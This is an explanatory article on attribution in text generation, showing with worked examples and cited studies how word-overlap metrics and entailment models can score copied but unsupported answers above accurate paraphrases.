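# Word overlap and attribution: why copied text can score well without being supported by its source

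## What support means and how word overlap is measured

In research on systems that write text, attribution means that a given source supports everything a statement says. It matters for any system meant to work from documents, such as a summariser, a search assistant that answers from web pages, or a chatbot that looks things up in a company's files before it replies. These systems sometimes add material that is not in their documents or garble what is, and people can check only a small share of the output by hand. Developers therefore rely on grounding metrics, which are automatic scores meant to measure how far a source supports an answer. Papers also call these faithfulness, factual consistency or attribution metrics.

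Some grounding metrics count shared words. Others are trained models that take a source and an answer and return a score. Many metrics of both kinds give higher scores to answers with more word overlap, meaning answers that reuse more of the source's words or word sequences. Overlap and support often go together, since a system that copies a whole sentence is unlikely to misstate it. But they are different properties, because an answer can rearrange the source's words into a claim that contradicts the source, or convey the source's content accurately in almost entirely new words. To tell them apart, we need a definition of support that doesn't mention wording and exact definitions of overlap.

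### Support, truth and usefulness

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used definition of support in its Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s".

Rashkin and colleagues' running example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source gives his dates (25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001) and the album's release in November 1968. It doesn't give his age at the time, but a reader can subtract his birth date from the release date and get 25, so the statement counts as supported. Arithmetic across several facts can also support a statement. A source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes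 for three films supports a total of 558 minutes for "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy, even though the figure 558 does not appear in the source. Rashkin and colleagues count this as a harder case, because the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

Sentences in a conversation must be interpreted in context before anyone can test them. To test "He was 25 years old", a reader must know who "he" is and what moment the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the "according to" test to the sentence's explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning in context but can stand alone. The full definition has four conditions: the system supplies the source passages along with the sentence; the sentence is interpretable in its context; its explicature is a standalone declarative statement; and that statement passes the test, read relative to the time of speaking.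 The time matters for a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", because its meaning depends on when it is said.

In the human studies, annotators first saw the output without the source and judged whether they could interpret it. The researchers hid the source because readers who can see it tend to forgive unclear output and fill the gaps themselves. Annotators then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. Under the instructions, an output was not fully attributable if even one phrase was misleading, left out important context or changed a small detail.

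That verdict is coarse for long answers. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that a polished response can mix supported and unsupported claims, which a single judgment cannot separate, and that work on attribution typically scores claims or sentences instead. For example, *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a verifier by deciding whether a source supports a claim. The judge gives each statement 1 if its cited passages together fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

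Whether a source supports a statement does not depend on whether the statement is true. A claim taken accurately from a mistaken source is attributable, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to separate measures. A true statement can also lack support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news article about the race for London mayor that never mentions the year. A model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article did not support that date. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call a summary with such an addition accurate but inconsistent. The BEGIN benchmark of Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, labels unverifiable content "not attributable" whether or not it is true.

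Researchers disagree about whether a system should meet this strict standard. Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual, as a good sports report does. But their own data give some reason for strictness, since more than 90% of the additions that their annotators could not trace to the article were wrong. A metric can measure support properly under either policy, as long as it does not count a statement as supported just because it is true.

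Usefulness is also different from support. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks where the band One Direction are from. The model answers London, England, and adds a connection to Mullingar that is correct but not in the passage it was given. The response gives the user what they wanted, but it is only partly supported. An answer can also be fully supported because it quotes its passage exactly, yet be useless because it doesn't address the question.

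### Entailment as a grounding metric

The "according to" test needs a human hearer. The usual automatic substitute is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first very large NLI collection, with 570,152 sentence pairs. Workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The examples in their instructions for "Two dogs are running through a field" were "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

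To use an NLI model as a grounding metric, a developer gives it the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and takes the model's probability of entailment as the score. The order matters because a short answer rarely entails a long document, even when the document entails the answer. Neutral counts as failure, as contradiction does, because a source that neither entails nor contradicts a statement does not support it.

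There is good evidence that natural language inference (NLI) models judge consistency better than word overlap does. *TRUE* (2022) compared a dozen metrics on 11 collections of human-labelled text. It scored each metric by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, in percent, that the metric ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing would score 50. Averaged over nine of the collections, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters scored 81.5, and word-level F1, an overlap measure, scored 63.8.

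NLI differs from attribution in some ways, though. Bowman's workers could use what they knew about the world, whereas AIS annotators must assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. NLI premises are also short, averaging about 14 words in Bowman's collection, while real sources run to many sentences. Longer texts can mislead an NLI model. When Laban and colleagues gave one a whole document and a three-sentence summary, it returned an entailment probability of 0.91, although the document did not support the last sentence. They then scored every document sentence against every summary sentence and kept the highest score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and, for the unsupported sentence, 0.04, which lowered the overall score to their average of 0.67.

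The definition of entailment does not mention shared vocabulary. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) gives examples. "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", although the two sentences have no words in common. "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" does not entail "The young man is giving the old man a hug", although every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. Whether a trained model follows this definition is an empirical question.

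### Five ways to count shared words

One small example will do for all the common overlap measures. The source is:

*The drug reduced pain in adults but did not reduce pain in children.*

Answer A, "The drug reduced pain in children", is extractive, meaning mostly in the source's own wording, but the source contradicts it. Answer B, "Children got no pain relief from the medicine", is abstractive, meaning mostly in new wording, and the source supports it. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the source has 13 words, A has 6 and B has 8.

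**K-Precision** is the share of an answer's words that also occur in the source:

K-Precision = (answer words that occur in the source) / (words in the answer)

All six words of A occur in the source, so A scores 6/6 = 1.00. Only three of B's eight words do ("children", "pain" and "the"), so B scores 3/8 = 0.375. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* introduced the measure on the grounds that an answer may use only a small part of its source and should not lose marks for what it leaves out. The score does not depend on word order or on the role of each word. In the George Harrison example, the "25" in his age counts as a match because 25 occurs in his date of birth. Changing his age to 29 would not change the score, because he died on a 29th.

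**Word-level F1** also takes account of how much of the source the answer uses. With n shared words,

P = n / (words in the answer), R = n / (words in the source), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which simplifies to 2n divided by the combined length of the two texts. A scores 12/19 = 0.63 and B scores 6/21 = 0.29. The formula became standard in question answering through *SQuAD* (2016), which compares a system's answer with answers that people wrote, and *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses it for that purpose. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) put the passage behind a human reply in the place of the reference answer and called the result Knowledge F1. The change makes the score sensitive to the length of the source. If the drug sentence stood in a passage of 130 words that added no further matches, A's F1 would drop from 0.63 to 0.09, with no change in what the source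 supports.

SQuAD's version drops "a", "an" and "the" before counting, which changes the two scores to 0.59 and 0.21. The shift is small, but it is enough that F1 scores from different programs may not be comparable.

**ROUGE-L** adds word order. It replaces n by the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

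P = LCS / (words in the answer), R = LCS / (words in the source), F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary F1. Lin designed the measure in *ROUGE* to compare a summary with one written by a person, and the Document Understanding Conference evaluations used a β so large that only recall counted. For grounding, the source replaces the human summary. An example from Lin shows the effect of word order. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of four words with "police killed the gunman", so word-level F1 gives both 0.75. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 but the second, which reverses the roles, only 0.5.

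In the drug example, using the LCS to account for word order widens the gap in favour of the wrong answer. All of A's words occur in the same order in the source, with a gap in the middle, so its LCS is 6 and its score is again 12/19 = 0.63. B shares the words "children", "pain" and "the" with the source, but they occur there in reverse order, so its LCS is 1 and its score is 2/21 = 0.10.

**Coverage** and **density** come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news summaries. They wanted to describe how writers borrow from an article, not to judge whether the result is right. Their procedure moves through the summary from left to right. At each position it takes the longest run of words that also occurs as a run in the source, records that run as a fragment and continues after it. A word with no match counts as new. If |f| is the length of a fragment,

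coverage = (sum of |f|) / (words in the answer)

density = (sum of |f|²) / (words in the answer)

Density squares the length of each copied fragment, so one long fragment counts for more than several short ones with the same total length. In a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words, coverage is 0.7 and density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Answer A breaks into "the drug reduced pain in" (five words) and "children" (one), so its coverage is 6/6 = 1.00 and its density is (25 + 1)/6 = 4.33. B has three fragments of one word each, so its coverage and density are both 3/8 = 0.375.

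| Measure | Answer A (copied, unsupported) | Answer B (reworded, supported) |
|---|---|---|
| K-Precision | 1.00 | 0.375 |
| Word-level F1 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.375 |
| Density | 4.33 | 0.375 |

Every measure gives the higher score to the answer that the source contradicts. A third answer, "The drug reduced pain in adults", is copied and correct, yet it gets the same K-Precision, F1, ROUGE-L and coverage as A. Its density is higher, 6.00 against 4.33, but only because it happens to be one unbroken stretch of the source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes the general point that word overlap cannot distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, because both share the claim's vocabulary.

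The table also has two identical rows, for coverage and K-Precision. The two measures are equal if one-word matches count as fragments, because every answer word that occurs in the source then belongs to some fragment. Rajaee and colleagues define word overlap for NLI in the same way, as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, so research on question answering, summarisation and inference uses much the same measure. It is worth checking whether an implementation counts one-word matches, because the text of Grusky and colleagues includes them but their printed pseudocode, followed exactly, skips them. Under the pseudocode, A would have a coverage of 0.83 and a density of 4.17, and B would have zero for both.

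Grusky and colleagues warn that a summary can rearrange an article's words to convey ideas that the article does not contain. People still use low overlap as a sign of trouble and high overlap as a sign of safety. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) cube the share of a summary that does not overlap with the source, then divide by the same quantity for a human-written summary. They treat a ratio above 2, computed on pairs of adjacent words, as a sign of high hallucination risk. This is a reasonable way to choose summaries for manual review, but it would miss Answer A. Every adjacent pair in that answer, including "in children", occurs in the source, so its ratio is zero.

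### Spurious correlates

Word overlap is a poor guide in the drug example, but that example is unusual. In many collections of real output, the copied answers are mostly supported and the unsupported answers mostly contain new words, so a count of shared words usually matches human judgments. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that summarisation systems with higher coverage also tend to get higher scores from trained faithfulness metrics, and pointed out that this leaves it unclear whether those systems are more faithful or merely copy more.

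Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, whose own tests found trained metrics tracking density more closely than human scores, give the problem a formal definition. Let x be a source and y an answer. H(x, y) is the human score, F(x, y) is the metric's score, and S(x, y) is some simple attribute such as word overlap. Let p_eval be the collection of examples that researchers ordinarily use to evaluate the metric, and p_test a collection that someone has built with care to pull S and H apart. S is a spurious correlate if it correlates with H in p_eval but not in p_test. The metric F is spuriously correlated with S if two things hold:

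1. F and H correlate highly in p_eval but not in p_test.
2. F still correlates with S in p_test.

Their example is a collection of dialogue replies in which every reply is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would separate good replies from bad ones extremely well in that collection, but it would be of little use if all the replies were grammatical.

The same thing happens with copying. Suppose people have labelled 100 answers, and a metric counts copied answers as supported and reworded ones as unsupported.

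| Collection | Copied, supported | Copied, unsupported | Reworded, supported | Reworded, unsupported | Rule is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p_eval) | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90 of 100 |
| Balanced (p_test) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 of 100 |

In the ordinary collection, the correlation between copying and support is (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / (50 × 50) = 0.8, which would be an excellent result for a grounding metric. In the balanced collection, the correlation is zero, and the rule predicts support no better than chance. The rule's correlation with copying is 1 in both collections because it measures only copying. These results meet both conditions of the definition.

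On this definition, whether a correlate is spurious depends on which two collections are compared. The copying rule really is right on 90% of the ordinary collection, and it will stay that accurate for a system that keeps producing answers in the proportions of the top row. Its accuracy can fall if those proportions change, for instance because a new model paraphrases more or because developers have begun to train against the metric. The overall score doesn't reveal this weakness, since a verifier that was right on 90% of answers of every kind would also score about 90% on the ordinary collection. Telling the two apart requires a breakdown by group. On the 90 answers where copying and support agree, the copying rule gets all 90 right and the verifier about 81. On the ten where they disagree, the rule gets none right and the verifier about nine.

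## How copied wording can fail to be supported

Copied text can lose its support within a sentence, when the answer reorders the source's words or leaves out a few that mattered. It can also lose its support across sentences, even when each one is copied exactly, because the answer places together sentences that were separate in the source or omits context they needed. A metric that scores each sentence separately can catch the first kind of error but will usually miss the second.

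### Within a sentence

Swapping two words can reverse who did what, or which thing went where. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words, contrasts "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". If the first is the source, the second has a K-Precision of 1.00 and a ROUGE-L of 0.67. The accurate paraphrase "flights to Florida from NYC" gets only 0.80 and 0.55, so even ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, gives the wrong answer a higher score. A program generated many of the pairs by swapping words or phrases of the same type, such as two places or two adjectives. Human raters compared 47,290 of these swaps with the original Wikipedia sentences and judged that 88% had changed the meaning. HANS, a test set for NLI models, contains similar pairs built from sentence templates.

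Leaving words out can do as much damage. Answer A in the drug example omits the middle of its source, including the negation. An answer can also drop a condition. Suppose a clinic's terms read "the clinic will refund the fee if you cancel a day ahead", and a chatbot tells a patient "The clinic will refund the fee". That answer is one unbroken copy, so it gets the highest coverage and density possible for its length.

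Whether a source supports a clause can also depend on the verb or adverb that introduces it. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, point out that "Jane thinks that Bill bought bread" entails neither that Bill bought bread nor that he didn't. Words such as "allegedly", "hope" and "believe" have the same effect. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" does entail that the balloon hit it, while "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not establish whether it did. An answer that copies only the clause about the balloon has the same overlap in both cases.

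People labelled a sample of the study's sentence pairs with about 98% accuracy, but the language models of the time did much worse. On 900 pairs in which the second sentence dropped an adverb such as "allegedly", the best model, an early version of GPT-4, was right 70% of the time, and the others were right between 5% and 38% of the time. Those models are now old, so the figures don't show how well current ones would do, but the pairs are still a quick test for any verifier.

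An answer can also change a single number or name. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) turns "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" into a claim about two thirds of schools. With the original sentence as the source, the altered one has a K-Precision of 0.75. There would be no penalty at all if the new words occurred elsewhere in the source, as with George Harrison's age. The penalty also shrinks as answers get longer. In a 50-word answer, one wrong word that isn't in the source lowers the score by 0.02.

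Some typologies of summary errors already name these problems. The typology in TofuEval, a benchmark for dialogue summaries, includes mis-referencing, stating opinion as fact, and errors of tense or modality, according to *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection.

### Between sentences

A pronoun that was clear in the source can seem to refer to something else without the sentences around it. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) describe a news article about a North Korean cargo ship that Mexico was holding. In the article, "They will soon be sent back to North Korea" refers to the crew. One summary put that sentence after two others about the ship. The first of these mentioned "the vessel and crew", so "they" seemed to include the ship.

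The remedy is to rewrite the sentence so that it keeps its meaning when it stands alone. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined this task in *Decontextualization* and trained models to do it. Replacing "they" with "the crew members" breaks up the copied stretch, so the rewritten sentence has a lower density than the copied one, even though the source supports it better.

The order of sentences carries meaning too, because readers tend to take the earlier event as the cause of the later one. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent, and Amy then leaves him and goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1,303 accurate summaries of stories, keeping the events but putting them in a misleading order. They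 then measured how well existing metrics could tell the accurate versions from the misleading ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50. ROUGE scored about 54, because the two versions use nearly the same words. FactScore, which splits a text into facts and checks each one separately, scored 50. The same language model scored 64 when it judged the whole text at once. The researchers' own metric, which checks the order of events as well as the facts, scored only 65. The models in these tests were small by current standards, but a stronger model would not fix a method that discards the order of events before checking the facts.

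Selective quotation copies every word accurately but misleads through what it leaves out. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) studies headlines that change a speaker's meaning by taking their words out of context. Selectively reported figures can mislead in the same way. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a German newspaper's report of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that "only half" of respondents called ARD's political orientation balanced and that 22% said it tended to the left. It left out how the remaining 28% or so answered, so a reader could easily conclude that most of the public sees a left-wing bias.

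A related problem affects systems that write an answer in their own words and attach quotations as evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with a verbatim quote. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one accurate quote to 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Nearly all of the rest had partial support. No model had full support for more than 78.3% of its claims. Claude's claims were mostly sound. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Checking that a quote is genuine is useful, but it doesn't establish that the quote supports the whole claim.

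### How often whole copied sentences mislead

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal) provides the fullest evidence on errors between sentences. It examines 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 extractive systems from the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The systems copied whole sentences or, in one case, parts of sentences, and kept them in their original order. Copying therefore could not introduce a wrong name or number within a passage, so any error had to come from how the passages fitted together or from what was left out.

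One of the articles, about Mount Everest, opens with the fact that most climbers who try to reach the summit fail. "But they do leave their trash," it continues, thousands of pounds of it, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to climb up and collect some. One summary dropped the sentences about trash, so "that's why" referred to the failed climbs, as if the army were going up because other people hadn't reached the top. A second summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the peak. A third opened with "But they do leave their trash", so readers could not tell who "they" were or what "but" contrasted with.

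Two annotators labelled each summary for five types of problem. Four types concern coreference (what a pronoun or phrase refers to) and discourse (how sentences connect), and the annotators settled their differences on these after labelling. The fifth type was being misleading in some other way, which they counted only if both of them thought the summary was.

| Type | What goes wrong | Summaries | Does the source still entail the summary? |
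|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun or a phrase such as "the man" refers to something different than in the article | 63 (3.9%) | No |
| Incomplete coreference | A pronoun or phrase has no clear referent | 247 (15.4%) | Yes |
| Incorrect discourse | A connective or fragment attaches to the wrong text and implies a false link | 18 (1.1%) | No |
| Incomplete discourse | A connective or fragment lacks the text it needs | 171 (10.7%) | Yes |
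| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression | 79 (4.9%) | Yes |
| At least one of these | | 484 (30.3%) | |

The last column follows the researchers' own classification. Their example of other misleading information is a summary about a steak-eating contest. It mentions the football players and wrestlers who took part and says the contest wasn't close, but leaves out the 124-pound woman who beat them all.

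Taking the first three sentences of the article produced only 0.05 problems per summary. The most misleading extracts came from two "oracle" systems, which pick the text with the highest word overlap, measured by ROUGE, with a summary written by a person. These systems produced 0.63 and 1.04 problems per summary.

### Existing metrics and EXTEVAL

Zhang, Wan and Bansal then tested whether five existing metrics could detect these problems. ROUGE-2 counts the adjacent word pairs that a summary shares with the human-written summary. FactCC is an entailment model, and DAE applies an entailment test to each grammatical link between two words. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. BERTScore precision measures how close each word of the summary is to the most similar word in the article, using vectors that reflect each word's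 context. The table gives each metric's Pearson correlations with the human labels, with signs set so that a higher number means better detection. "Overall" is the number of problem types in a summary.

| Metric | Incorrect coreference | Incomplete coreference | Incorrect discourse | Incomplete discourse | Other misleading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
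| FactCC | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| EXTEVAL | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

FactCC and DAE did badly because they gave nearly every copied summary an almost perfect score. FactCC's average was at least 0.90 out of 1 for 15 of the 16 systems, and DAE's average error was never above 0.02. FactCC was trained with unaltered source sentences as its examples of faithful text, so it had learned to classify any sentence copied from the source as faithful.

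EXTEVAL, the researchers' own metric, adds up four scores:

1. A coreference model groups the words that refer to the same thing, once in the article and once in the summary. The first score is 1 if some mention belongs to a different group in the summary than in the article.
2. The second is 1 if a group in the summary starts with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man" that was not the first mention in the article.
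3. The third is 1 if a connective such as "but" or "however" has lost the sentence it depends on, or if a fragment has lost the one before it.
4. The fourth, between 0 and 1, is the difference between the average sentiment of the summary's sentences and that of the article's.

EXTEVAL's overall correlation of 0.54 is the best in the table, but it probably overstates how well the metric works. EXTEVAL's list of connectives came from frequent words in the same data, and the annotators saw the output of the same coreference model it uses, though with a warning that the model made mistakes. On an older set of human ratings of four extractive systems, EXTEVAL's correlation was only 0.10, against 0.13 for BERTScore. Its warnings about incorrect coreference are still useful, since 28 of the 32 were right, but it found fewer than half of the cases that the annotators had marked.

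### Strict and broad definitions of support

Sources fail to support at most 81 of the copied summaries, or 5.1%, rather than 30.3%, because only the two "incorrect" types are failures of entailment. The two oracle systems also inflate the total. They account for 167 of the 578 problems that the annotators marked, but nobody could deploy them because they need a human-written summary to work from.

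A second study of the extractive system MatchSum, which averaged 0.22 problems per summary in the *Extractive is not Faithful* data, had more favourable results. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators apply the AIS test to 200 MatchSum summaries, also of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The annotators judged 90.0% of the summaries interpretable and 99.4% of those attributable. Copied text from search engines is likewise almost always supported.

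Most of the disagreement comes from how support is defined. Under a strict definition, an answer is supported if everything it states follows from the source, while under a broad one, it is supported if it wouldn't leave a reader with a belief that the source doesn't justify. Suppose the source says that a drug reduced pain in adults and doubled their risk of stroke. The answer "The drug reduced pain in adults" is supported under the strict definition but not under the broad one.

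Sentences with dangling pronouns are borderline cases. If the source says that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple, the sentence "He eats an apple" doesn't make clear who "he" is. Zhang, Wan and Bansal treat such sentences as entailed but ambiguous. Under AIS, the sentence fails because it is uninterpretable. If all the incomplete coreferences counted as strict failures, the 5% could rise to as much as 20%. The 90% of MatchSum summaries rated interpretable may be too high a figure. Two experts who rated 50 summaries were stricter than the regular annotators, and the two groups agreed on this question no more often than chance.

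Strict labels, with a stated rule for pronouns, are better for testing whether a metric measures support or copying. Broad labels are less reliable. At least one of the two annotators called 149 summaries misleading, but they agreed on only 79 of these, even after a second look. Metrics scored against broad labels also lose marks for missing problems they were never meant to detect. From the counts above, a metric that judged entailment perfectly would have an overall correlation of only about 0.25 if the 81 summaries had no other problems, and about 0.64 if each had one more. FactCC's 0.11 is still poor, but the fair comparison is with these figures rather than with 1. The strict definition also suits a filter that checks claims one by one for readers who have the source in front of them.

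The broad definition is better when people will act on an answer without opening the source, as with medical advice or a contract summary. In an example from *Beware of deception* (2023), a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's e-census leaves out that the government would provide them. An LLM judge can check for such omissions if its instructions mention them. One checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes an item on whether a summary omits a "critical qualifying condition, limitation, or exception" that changes the interpretation. It is best to report this result separately from the strict score to distinguish unsupported claims, which need correcting, from misleading ones, which need more context.

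Omissions are hard to detect automatically because there is no wrong sentence to find. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested methods on 80 pairs of summaries that differed in whether they included a particular fact. The best existing method they tried, an NLI model, scored 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5. Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. It scored up to 0.83 when averaged over several changes and 0.78 with a single change. The single-change score fell to 0.61 once they subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning, so the method was picking up much of its signal from wording.

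## Why trained entailment models treat overlap as support

Like FactCC, ordinary NLI models tend to accept copied text, but they learn to do so from training data that nobody designed for that purpose. The same tendency affects their judgments of support when researchers use them as grounding metrics, as they have on the BEGIN dialogue benchmark.

### How a training set teaches the shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suggested that NLI models might rely on three simple heuristics instead of the meaning of sentences. They counted how often each heuristic gives the right answer in MNLI, a widely used crowdsourced dataset with 392,702 training pairs.

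| Heuristic | Mistaken rule | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A text entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A text entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
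| Constituent | A text entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence consists of the premise's words, so the counts in the top row include those in the rows below. Copied answers fit these heuristics closely. For example, "The clinic will refund the fee" is a constituent of its source, but it leaves out the condition about cancelling a day ahead.

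A model that labelled every full-overlap pair "entailment" would be right on 2,158 of the 2,419 such pairs in the training set, or 89%. Its 261 mistakes would make up less than 0.07% of the training set, so training would do very little to correct the rule. The model could also get 133 of those 261 pairs right by adding a second crude rule, that a negation found only in the premise signals contradiction, as in "I don't care" and "I care". That leaves 128 pairs from which it could learn about word order and sentence structure, such as the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

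*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) breaks down nearly the same data by label. Full overlap occurs in 1.6% of entailment pairs, 0.05% of neutral pairs and 0.13% of contradictions. It is rare under all three labels, but about 31 times as common in entailment pairs as in neutral ones.

The imbalance probably comes from how people write examples. Someone who has to write a sentence that a text doesn't support will usually add a new person, object or action, which brings in new words. Few people would think to reverse the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues expected the same problem in any NLI dataset written by crowd workers. Having a language model write the examples doesn't remove it. Zhang and Pavlick used Llama-2-7B to generate 1.8 million pairs in the style of MNLI, and 92% of the pairs with full overlap were labeled as entailment, compared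 with 90% in MNLI itself.

### The HANS test

An ordinary test set can't reveal this reliance on overlap, because it has as few counterexamples as the training set. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each heuristic gives the right answer for five templates and the wrong answer for another five, with 1,000 pairs per template, so guessing would score 50%. Every word of every hypothesis occurs in its premise, so K-Precision is 1.00 throughout and can't distinguish the entailed hypotheses from the others.

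The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations for a low score. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense even with subject and object swapped, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the template needed.

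The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of four models trained on MNLI got right. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, SPINN uses a diagram of each sentence's grammar, and BERT was the leading model when the tests were run.

| Model | MNLI test set | Heuristic is right: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Heuristic is wrong: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
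| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

All four models labeled almost every pair "entailment". BERT's better averages come from a few kinds of sentence. It was right on 39% of the pairs whose hypothesis relied on misreading a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists". When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, it was right on 0%. It also accepted 92% of the hypotheses that dropped an adverb such as "probably", which is the same error as accepting a copy of a news report with "allegedly" removed.

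The sentences in HANS are odd enough that people might struggle with them too, but three linguists who hadn't seen HANS before got 97% right. The average for 95 crowd workers was only 76%, even after the researchers had excluded another 105 for failing simple control questions. The workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and on the rest (77%), so although they found the sentences hard, they were not treating overlap as entailment.

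### Data or architecture

BERT failed on subject-object swaps even though it had the relevant grammatical knowledge. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a verb's subject from its object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI had not taught BERT how this information affects entailment.

To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs in the style of HANS to the training set, about 8% of its original size, and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA still got only 26% of the misleading overlap pairs right, because it doesn't receive word order as input and so can't learn to use it.

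A perfect score on familiar templates could come from memorisation, so the researchers also withheld some templates from training. With the adverb templates withheld, BERT still learned to treat "certainly" and "probably" differently, scoring 96% on the first and 84% on the second. But when they withheld the passives that do support their hypotheses, BERT got none of them right. The training data still included misleading passives, from which BERT had apparently learned to reject all passives. On a separate collection of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on misleading sentences from 28% to 73% for short ones, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

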